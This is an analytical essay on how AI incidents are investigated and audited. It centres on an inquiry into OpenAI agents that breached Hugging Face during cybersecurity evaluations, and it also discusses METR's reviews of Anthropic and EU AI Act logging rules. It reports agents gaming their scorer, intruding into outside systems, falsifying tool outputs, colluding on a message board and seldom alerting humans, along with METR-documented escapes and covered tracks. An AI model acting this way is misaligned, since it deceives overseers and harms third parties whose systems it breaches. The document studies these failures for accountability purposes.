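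This test is important for inferring motives because a search for signs of intrusion finds the agents that intruded most, and their reasons may be unusual. If the investigators had stopped at 285 transcripts, they could have described those agents accurately and still been wrong about the several hundred others.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which were needed to tell whether an agent formed a plan before or after it read somebody else's. The investigators found moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the other times from those. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out because the method is inaccurate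 where known times are sparse. Tempe's investigators, by contrast, had a log accurate to fractions of a second.

### How they classified motives

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, between about eight and nine in the morning (UTC) on 11 July. They had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read those transcripts and label every motive that each agent had expressed. One agent could have several labels:

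| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the scorer, its source code or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

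The labels add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four motives, and the gap between 97 and 89 is weak evidence of which one mattered more. The primary motive that the analysis agents chose for each agent is more informative. About 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, while about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other runs. Wijk and colleagues think that even these two were often hard to tell apart. A record of another run might contain an answer, but it might also show how the scorer had treated that run.

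The agents were less single-minded than calling this their leading goal suggests. They often had no clear account of how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and hoped to find something interesting and share it. One agent was the first able to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and then coordinated much of the attack. It wrote that it might find earlier agents' logs for its own task, that it had plenty of budget left, and that it could help the others. Its reasons fit three or four rows of the table.

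The sample covers agents that joined when the attack was already under way. The search for Hugging Face credentials had started two days earlier, when the agent that founded the message board wanted to see a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. The agents that started the attack may have had different motives from those that joined later, or the same motives in different proportions.

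Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the labels closely and say there may be errors. The table alone would be weak evidence of what several hundred agents were trying to do.

### Checking the motive against behaviour

The conclusion is more convincing because the agents' actions fit it, including some that make little sense otherwise. By 10 July, before anybody had broken into Hugging Face, most messages on the board concerned ways to trick the scorer. The agents were trying to swap their targets for easier ones, tamper with the grading and falsify their transcripts. An agent that merely lacked an answer would have no reason to do any of this, and these agents already had the answers.

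Some agents also ended their own runs to get information about the scorer. It ran only after an agent had finished, when that agent could no longer learn anything from it, so these agents first set up scripts that would report back to the board once the scorer started. One had a very large budget left and hesitated, but others persuaded it to go ahead. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it thought its score was already lost, as several did because they were "poisoned".

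One leading agent, which had assigned work to many others, sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the machines running the ExploitGym targets. They found none, and the leading agent then appears to have abandoned the attack. This is what one would expect if access to Hugging Face was only a way to reach those machines, but the agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

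The transcripts also give evidence of whether the agents knew they were doing something unacceptable. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised the behaviour as unintended, and no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike Langley's driver, who could appeal to a norm more important than the traffic laws, this agent admitted breaking a norm and offered nothing that outweighed it.

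One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which had found the stolen credentials, vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. But of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

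### When the record contains false entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7 per cent, contained tool outputs that an agent had deliberately falsified, so the result shown was not the one the command had produced. The agents had developed the methods together, and where they stated an aim, it was to fool the automated scorer they expected to read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about deceiving people. Among the worst examples was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description.

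All the falsified outputs that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot. This is somewhat reassuring, but a good forgery would be designed to be hard to find, and they say they can't rule one out. They argue that these experiments fall far short of a forgery that leaves no trace, and that they would have expected to see attempts somewhere in between. Their count of falsified outputs is probably too low, because their automated search missed some cases that they later found by other means.

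The investigators had some protection against faked transcripts because the board was a separate record. An agent that faked a result in its own transcript would usually have discussed the method on the board, and other agents would have replied. Agents could have altered the board too, because they had gained administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. The investigators found attempts to delete messages but none that worked.

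The agents do not seem to have manipulated their chains of thought. A search found no agents planning to do so, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read their reasoning. One agent supposed that its thoughts weren't necessarily logged. This was lucky for the investigators, since their evidence about motives came mostly from this reasoning. They may not be able to rely on such evidence from agents that expect investigators to read it.

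### What the inquiry could not settle

The experiments with planted hints showed that reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody has doctored it. The obvious test would be to rerun the agents after truthfully telling them that no scorer would read their transcripts. If they handed in their flags and left Hugging Face alone, that would be strong evidence for the inferred goal. The investigators could not do this with the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

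Another possible explanation, which such a test might have exposed, is that training had inclined the agents to join whatever other agents were doing, and that what they wrote about scorers was not their reason for joining. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that agents began leaving each other notes during training in May, after tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach, and that the internal research model was trained while that unintended message board existed. A habit learned then could explain how readily agents took to the new board in July, but not why they spent days on the scorer in particular, so both explanations may be partly right.

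OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and OpenAI's safeguards and response. METR has called for broader inquiries into root causes, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

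OpenAI also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. It chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then, but the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued afterwards. The investigators had no transcripts of what the agents did after losing access to Hugging Face, which would have helped to test whether they had been after the scorer all along.

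The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The model made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the malicious change with the harmless description did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning.

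An analyst with this bias could skew the table of motives by choosing "wanted to understand the scorer" over the harsher "wanted to steal private data" wherever both fit the transcript. Wijk and colleagues also say they could not have counted on noticing if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, though they saw no sign that it had. Having a model from another developer label the same 100 transcripts would have been a fairly easy check.

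Finally, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, compared with over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they say they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission deserves some weight, mostly in judging the report's tone and emphasis.

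### The developers' own accounts

Before the investigation came out, the common understanding was that the agents had been after the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's analysis as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not what they wrote in their chains of thought, so an agent searching datasets for clues about a scorer would have looked to the company much like one searching for answers.

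OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day as the investigators' report and drew on their work. It describes the agents' actions as a by-product of "attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", and says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions relevant to their tasks. 89 of the 100 agents did have a label of that kind, but the description is gentler than the evidence supports. Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks couldn't be solved, and had moved on to making a false solution pass.

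The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Keeping the answers out of reach would mostly solve the problem if the agents were trying to get answers. If they were trying to deceive a scorer, OpenAI would also have to deal with impossible tasks and how training leads models to respond to them. To its credit, OpenAI's report lists the tendency to pursue a score by unintended means among its lessons. It also covers matters the outsiders could not examine, including the events in May. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

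In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its own models, so the developer was both investigating and giving the account. A developer has advantages as an investigator because it knows how it trained the model and may be able to run it again. It could also do the same checks as Wijk and colleagues, such as tracing random messages to see how many transcripts were missing. At OpenAI, the outside investigators thought to ask for that check, which showed that the first selection held less than a third of the relevant activity.

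## What access and independence does a third party need?

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more transcripts when they showed it that the first set was incomplete. They were at its offices by invitation, so they depended on its cooperation. If the housing office invited an auditor to examine its agent and then refused to produce the change log, the auditor could complain in the report but couldn't make the office hand it over.

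### The right to an answer

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, argue that auditing serves public accountability only if auditors have a right to truthful answers and are themselves accountable to the public. They describe how officials lose control of decisions they hand over to software. In one example, a personnel officer rates job candidates with a program. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post, leave her little time to do anything else, and have not trained her properly in its limitations. If a candidate asks why she rated them badly, she can answer honestly and still be wrong, because she doesn't know that the program is unsuitable for that post. The candidate may have a right to an answer from her, but not from the managers who pushed her to use the program or the company that designed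 it.

Somebody must be able to question all of these people. The public could do it if the office published enough, but Loi and Spielkamp accept that most people may lack the interest or skill. An auditor can do it for them, provided the auditor may ask specific questions, the office must answer truthfully, and somebody, not necessarily the auditor, can penalise the office if it doesn't. In finance, the law makes companies open their accounts to private auditing firms, and the state can penalise both the companies and the auditors. The public elects the legislature that makes those laws, so it has indirect control over both.

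Auditors have to face penalties too, or they could approve everything without risk. Loi and Spielkamp acknowledge that a legal basis is not enough, and note in a footnote that these systems often fail, "sometimes spectacularly".

A private company can also hire an auditor, whose right to answers comes from the contract. The public can then punish the company only by going to a competitor. Loi and Spielkamp count this as accountability only where a company's reputation depends on how well it controls its systems. This arrangement wouldn't work for the housing office, because tenants can't choose another one.

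They think auditing is still necessary when the results are good. Suppose a software company secretly gave a public office's system fairer principles than the government had asked for. People would be better off, but a company they never elected would be making policy.

Loi and Spielkamp then examined 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector, chosen from 172 in an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin. The guidelines clearly addressed the need to identify who is responsible for a system. They also included instructions for offices to document, test and monitor their systems, often under the heading of accountability. An office can do this without showing the results to anybody, and Loi and Spielkamp found little awareness that auditors need a right to see them. Only one researcher coded the documents. Most of them date from 2019 and 2020, so the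 review is better evidence of how public bodies thought about auditing then than of how they think about it now.

Investigators of AI agents do not yet have a general right of this kind, so most of what is known about useful access comes from investigators whom developers invited.

### What METR asked for

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Hugging Face attack prompted it, but METR already had many other cases. In May, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

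The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, while others fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes more broadly that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

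A list of 44 incidents can show that the problem is not confined to one company. It can't show whether the incidents had a common cause, or whether a developer's remedy for one would prevent the next. METR therefore wants investigators to establish what happened and then trace the behaviour back to its origins in training. Its requests for access match these questions fairly closely:

| Access | What it would help investigators find out |
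|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | What the agent did, how its reasoning changed, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents |
| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were active, how the developer trained the model, and what it plans to change |
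| Searches of the training data with an AI classifier | How often similar incidents happened during training |
| Retraining experiments that leave out part of the data | Whether that part of the training produced the behaviour |

One suggestion is that OpenAI's agents had learned in training to leave each other notes. Transcripts from July can't test this, because they show only what the agents did afterwards. A search of the training data could show how often agents had left notes and how often this had raised their scores, but even a strong pattern would be only a correlation. OpenAI could then retrain the model without the tasks in which agents had left notes and see whether the new version still looked for a message board. The terms of Wijk and colleagues' inquiry allowed neither test.

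Retraining a large model is expensive, so investigators would probably have to repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model. The result might not hold for the original model. METR also accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. A tenant whose subsidy has stopped can't wait for a retraining experiment and usually doesn't need one, because the tribunal only has to know how the agent handled one file.

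METR carries out such investigations itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting its list. Still, it would be hard to drop any item without giving up one of the questions.

### Why sending messages to a model is not enough

Outsiders often get much less than this. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues observed that recent audits of leading AI systems had mostly relied on black-box access, in which auditors send the system inputs and see only its outputs. They compared this with two other kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further to see what it can be made to do. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

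Auditors with only black-box access have to guess which inputs will expose a fault. Suppose an update makes the housing agent average a tenant's income only when the case notes contain a certain phrase, which appears in one file in 10,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 ordinary files has about a 90 per cent chance of never triggering the fault, while one who can read the change log might find the phrase in an afternoon.

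The experiment in which Anthropic's researchers planted a hidden goal in a model also suggests that black-box access limits what auditors can find, because the only team that failed to find the goal was the one with black-box access. Such access is still enough to prove some faults. If the agent cancels the subsidy of a test household that plainly qualifies, the auditor can demonstrate a violation without the weights. But the auditor can't infer from 1,000 correct answers that the system is sound. Casper and colleagues therefore also want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can tell how far to trust a clean result.

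Developers reasonably object that anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that doesn't release the weights, having them work at the developer's premises, and binding them to confidentiality, as financial auditors are. These measures reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it.

Investigators can also become targets of attacks. According to METR, attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in 2026, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case. METR (2026) sorts what it holds into four levels of sensitivity. Access to public models is at the second-lowest level, while the highest includes details of training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Stealing material at the highest level could do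 far more damage, so investigators have good reason to examine it at the developer's offices and leave it there.

Keeping outsiders away also makes developers less secure, because outsiders who are allowed to attack their systems can find vulnerabilities the developers have missed. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

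Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A confidentiality agreement can stop an investigator from passing a developer's methods to a competitor, but it may also stop the investigator from publishing the evidence for a conclusion. METR's dealings with Anthropic show that a confidential reviewer can achieve a lot even though the public may see little.

### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what it could publish

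Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low. When METR (2025) reviewed one of these reports, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented on Anthropic's redactions. This arrangement helps readers because a reviewer who has seen the redacted material can tell them whether it matters.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work people gave it. Anthropic again provided an unredacted version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which later drew on the material Anthropic provided, says the material included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

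The later review, published in May, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how they were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

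METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation. Like the housing agent in some of its files, Anthropic had reached the right result for inadequate reasons. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the conclusion would have approved it, and Anthropic might have used the faulty survey as evidence again for a more capable model. METR also said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review seems to have had some effect.

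The next assessment was much larger. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the resulting report, quotes METR's summary of the material it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

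METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The internal data were important because staff impressions alone would have been hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. But one person's work can speed up much more than the whole company's, and people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

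METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some of the most important findings did depend on it.

METR complains in its report, translated into German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should. Much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how it fitted together. Readers who can't see the evidence can't choose between those interpretations. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

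Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish answered for the company in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call.

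The roadmap argument is a good one, and it applies more to evidence about research methods than to most evidence about an incident. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the same redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. An outsider can't tell which reason was decisive for any particular passage, and Anthropic itself decided what to redact.

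As METR received more detailed information, it revised its understanding several times of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating. That is a strong argument for deep access. It is also a reason readers should be cautious about the public version, which gives them less detail than METR had when it was still changing its mind. Another independent body could read the full report and say whether it reached the same conclusions. Readers would then no longer depend on a single group's interpretation, and nobody would have to publish the roadmap.

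METR is also investigating incidents at Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to have METR investigate. This inquiry is separate from the study of Anthropic's research. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications contained no report on the incidents. The delay isn't suspicious, given how long METR expects a thorough investigation to take. Until METR reports, though, outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own assessment.

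### Who appoints and pays the investigator

METR gets its money from donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments. It had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a developer can't put it out of business by withholding a fee. But developers give it free use of their models, and it can't examine their internal records without their permission. Wijk and colleagues admitted that wanting to be invited back had affected some of their drafting, and donations don't remove that incentive.

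In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard: whoever checks a developer's decisions should be neither paid by the developer nor answerable to it, even when working inside its building. They say that at most AI laboratories, an outsider who disagrees can ask questions, warn people or publish, but can't stop anything.

An investigator who arrives after an incident may not need the power to stop a system, because a court or regulator can order a remedy once the investigator has established the facts. The power to publish findings without the developer's consent matters more, since courts and regulators can't act on findings they never receive.

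In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Visiting investigators have trouble knowing what to ask for. Permanent access should help, because someone who is already inside when an incident happens may know which logs exist and which engineer to talk to. But if the developer chooses the evaluators and can replace them, they have the same reason as invited investigators to avoid offending it.

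Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, could also choose the reviewer. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. METR published reviews of two sections in October and November anyway. If the trust had commissioned them, METR's invitation would have come from someone other than the managers whose work it was judging. But the trust is still part of Anthropic's own arrangements, and nothing in this example requires it to act.

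The White House tried to get developers to accept auditors without a law requiring it. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might have contractual rights against the company that hired them, but the accord itself gives the auditor no legal right to a truthful answer.

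California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report an enrolled auditor's misconduct. This addresses Loi and Spielkamp's demand that auditors answer to the public, because auditors on a public register have a reputation to lose. But the register would not give auditors access to a company's systems or records. Another law would have to require the audit and specify what the company must hand over.

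Developers can pay for investigations without choosing the investigators. A public body could collect a fee from every developer, appoint an investigator after a serious incident and pay the investigator from the fees. The developer could not cancel the contract, because it would be between the investigator and the public body. The public body would need enough expertise to choose well, and somebody would have to watch for investigators who hoped to work for the developers later.

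### What New York City's audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

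The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.4 and 0.3, and the impact ratio for women is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The law makes the employer publish this number but doesn't set a minimum. It relies on publicity to discourage employers from using biased tools.

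Very few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the documents that 391 employers would have to post if the law applied to them. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool because a person made the final choice. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A missing entry in an activity log is ambiguous in the same way.

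Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of algorithm auditing for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get the necessary data from employers and from the vendors who made the tools, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each problem is, but the difficulty over data is what one would expect from Loi and Spielkamp's argument, because the city had required employers to obtain an audit without giving the auditor a strong enough right to the information.

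The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited it in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They were not deciding whether each company had broken the law, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

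The department also relied largely on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce a law about software that candidates may not know exists. If an employer fails to post the required notice, candidates lack the information they need to complain.

New York's experience is evidence against this way of requiring audits, but only weak evidence against requiring them at all. A better law could make employers declare which tools they use and why they think any are exempt, so that an official could check the reasons. It could also require vendors to give auditors the data, and have the city inspect a random sample of employers each year instead of waiting for complaints. These changes would cost employers and the city more, and nobody has yet tested them on this law.

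Even with better enforcement, the audits would have a narrow purpose. A woman who learned that a tool selected women at three-quarters of the rate for men would have good reason to ask questions about her own rejection. She couldn't answer them from the ratio, which contains nothing about her application or what the tool did with it.

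## What do regulators need, and what can they demand?

New York's auditors calculated ratios for whole groups, but a regulator that takes up one person's complaint has to find out what happened in that case. To examine the cancelled housing subsidy, a regulator would need to know which system acted, on whose authority, towards what goal, under which rule and with what effect, and whether anybody had changed the record since. If it misidentified the system, it might order the office to correct a version of the agent that is no longer in use, and if it was wrong about who authorised the action, it might fine the wrong party.

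The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives authorities detailed powers to investigate AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. In the housing case, the office is the deployer and whoever built the agent is the provider. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. Not all of these duties apply yet, and the table shows what a regulator could use once they do.

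| Question | Record that answers it | EU power that obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | The version that was running, and the log of changes | Access to the provider's documentation (Article 74) |
| On whose authority? | The office's instructions to the agent, the agent's permissions, and any approvals | Demands for documents under product-safety law, which Article 74 extends to AI |
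| Towards what goal? | The documented purpose, the training data, and the agent's behaviour in many cases | Access to data sets (Article 74) and tests of the underlying model (Article 92) |
| Under which rule? | The rule in force that day, and how the software applied it | Access to documentation and, on two conditions, source code (Article 74) |
| With what effect? | The automatic logs and the payment records | Demands for documents and data, including the logs that operators must keep (Articles 12, 19 and 26) |
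| Is the record intact? | A hash or a second record that somebody else holds | Orders to keep data, and power to seal records during an inspection (Article 75a) |

The powers help least with the question about goals, because documents show only the goal the agent was assigned. To infer the goal it was pursuing, a regulator needs many cases or a working copy of the agent. The powers in the last row can stop people from altering a record after the regulator arrives, but they can't reveal earlier changes.

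### What operators have to record

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

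Article 12 doesn't prescribe a log format, and it lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can pick out a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

There is no such list for benefit decisions. The housing agent's provider could argue that the log entry "average 2,123, subsidy cancelled" is enough to monitor how the agent operates. An authority could reply that the same average fits both a lawful and an unlawful cancellation, so nobody could use the entry to identify a risk to tenants. The authority's argument seems better, but official guidance that logs must contain every fact the rule depends on would make it easier to win. The Commission has to issue guidelines on this part of the Act and could settle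 the point there.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that, under Article 13, providers must also document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. Without that documentation, even a complete log can be unreadable, like a robot's black box without its list of decision codes.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, and other laws may require longer. A tenant who has three months to appeal can file while the logs still exist, but the appeal can easily last until after they are deleted. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, can penalise an infringement up to five years after it happened, and by then an operator may have lawfully deleted the logs that would have proved it.

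Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident either, which is a real weakness. A housing office could replace the entry about the average with one about a late payslip and hand over a log that still had everything Article 12 requires. Giving an authority misleading information is punishable, but somebody would have to notice it first. A tribunal could still compare the log with the tenant's payslips and bank statements, so the Help Net Security article goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have altered it unnoticed. The article's author is developing a tool that signs agents' logs, and so has an interest in the point.

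Technical standards could fill these gaps. The relevant drafts are prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems. Neither was finished in April 2026, according to Help Net Security, and when the EU amended the Act in July, it still cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Once the Commission formally recognises a European standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. If the standard doesn't require tamper-evident logs, few companies will have a legal reason to produce them.

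### What applies now

The July 2026 amendments are known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In EU law a rule is "applicable" once a regulator can enforce it, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, and this can be long after the law containing it enters into force. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | What becomes applicable |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited practices |
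| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including the authorities' powers in Articles 74, 91 and 92 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, including Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | The final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

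So the powers to investigate took effect before the duty to keep the records that investigators need. National authorities have been able to use Article 74 since August 2026, but it gives them access to the documents and data of high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules defining that category. They can demand source code only to check requirements that don't apply yet. Until December 2027, an authority that asks for the housing agent's logs may learn that nobody kept any, which will be legal unless some other law required them.

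The EU also gave the slow appointment of national authorities as a reason for the delay. Both reasons have some merit, since a company can't follow an unwritten standard or answer to an authority that hasn't been appointed. But a basic duty to keep whatever logs a system already produces would have required neither a standard nor an authority.

Older systems get even more time. If the housing office started using its agent before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changed the agent's design, it would have until August 2030 to comply. A private employer with an equally old hiring tool might never have to comply, because the 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. This gives operators a reason to leave old systems unchanged, which are the least likely to have good logs.

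The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to many robots and vehicles. The Omnibus removed machinery from the products they cover directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including one on keeping logs, into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The Act already left cars mostly to their own safety laws, so an investigator of a crash like the one in Tempe would have to look in those laws for a duty to record what the software detected.

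### What the authorities can obtain

*Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out what national authorities can demand from the provider of a high-risk system. They get full access to its documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, remotely if appropriate. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

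This order makes sense for ordinary software. An authority might read that the agent "compares income with the limit", run test households through it, and find that it cancels some subsidies it shouldn't. If the authority still couldn't tell why, it could ask for the code and find the line that computes an average.

If the agent is built on a language model, there may be no such line of code. The code would show how the agent passes files to the model, while the averaging might come from the model's weights, which Article 74 doesn't mention. The authority would do better to rerun the tenant's file, but the model may belong to a company that has never dealt with the housing office.

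According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, an authority that can't finish its investigation because it can't get information about the underlying model may ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant. Wijk and colleagues learned from OpenAI's first set of transcripts how much a selection can leave out, so a national authority should probably ask how the AI Office chose what to supply.

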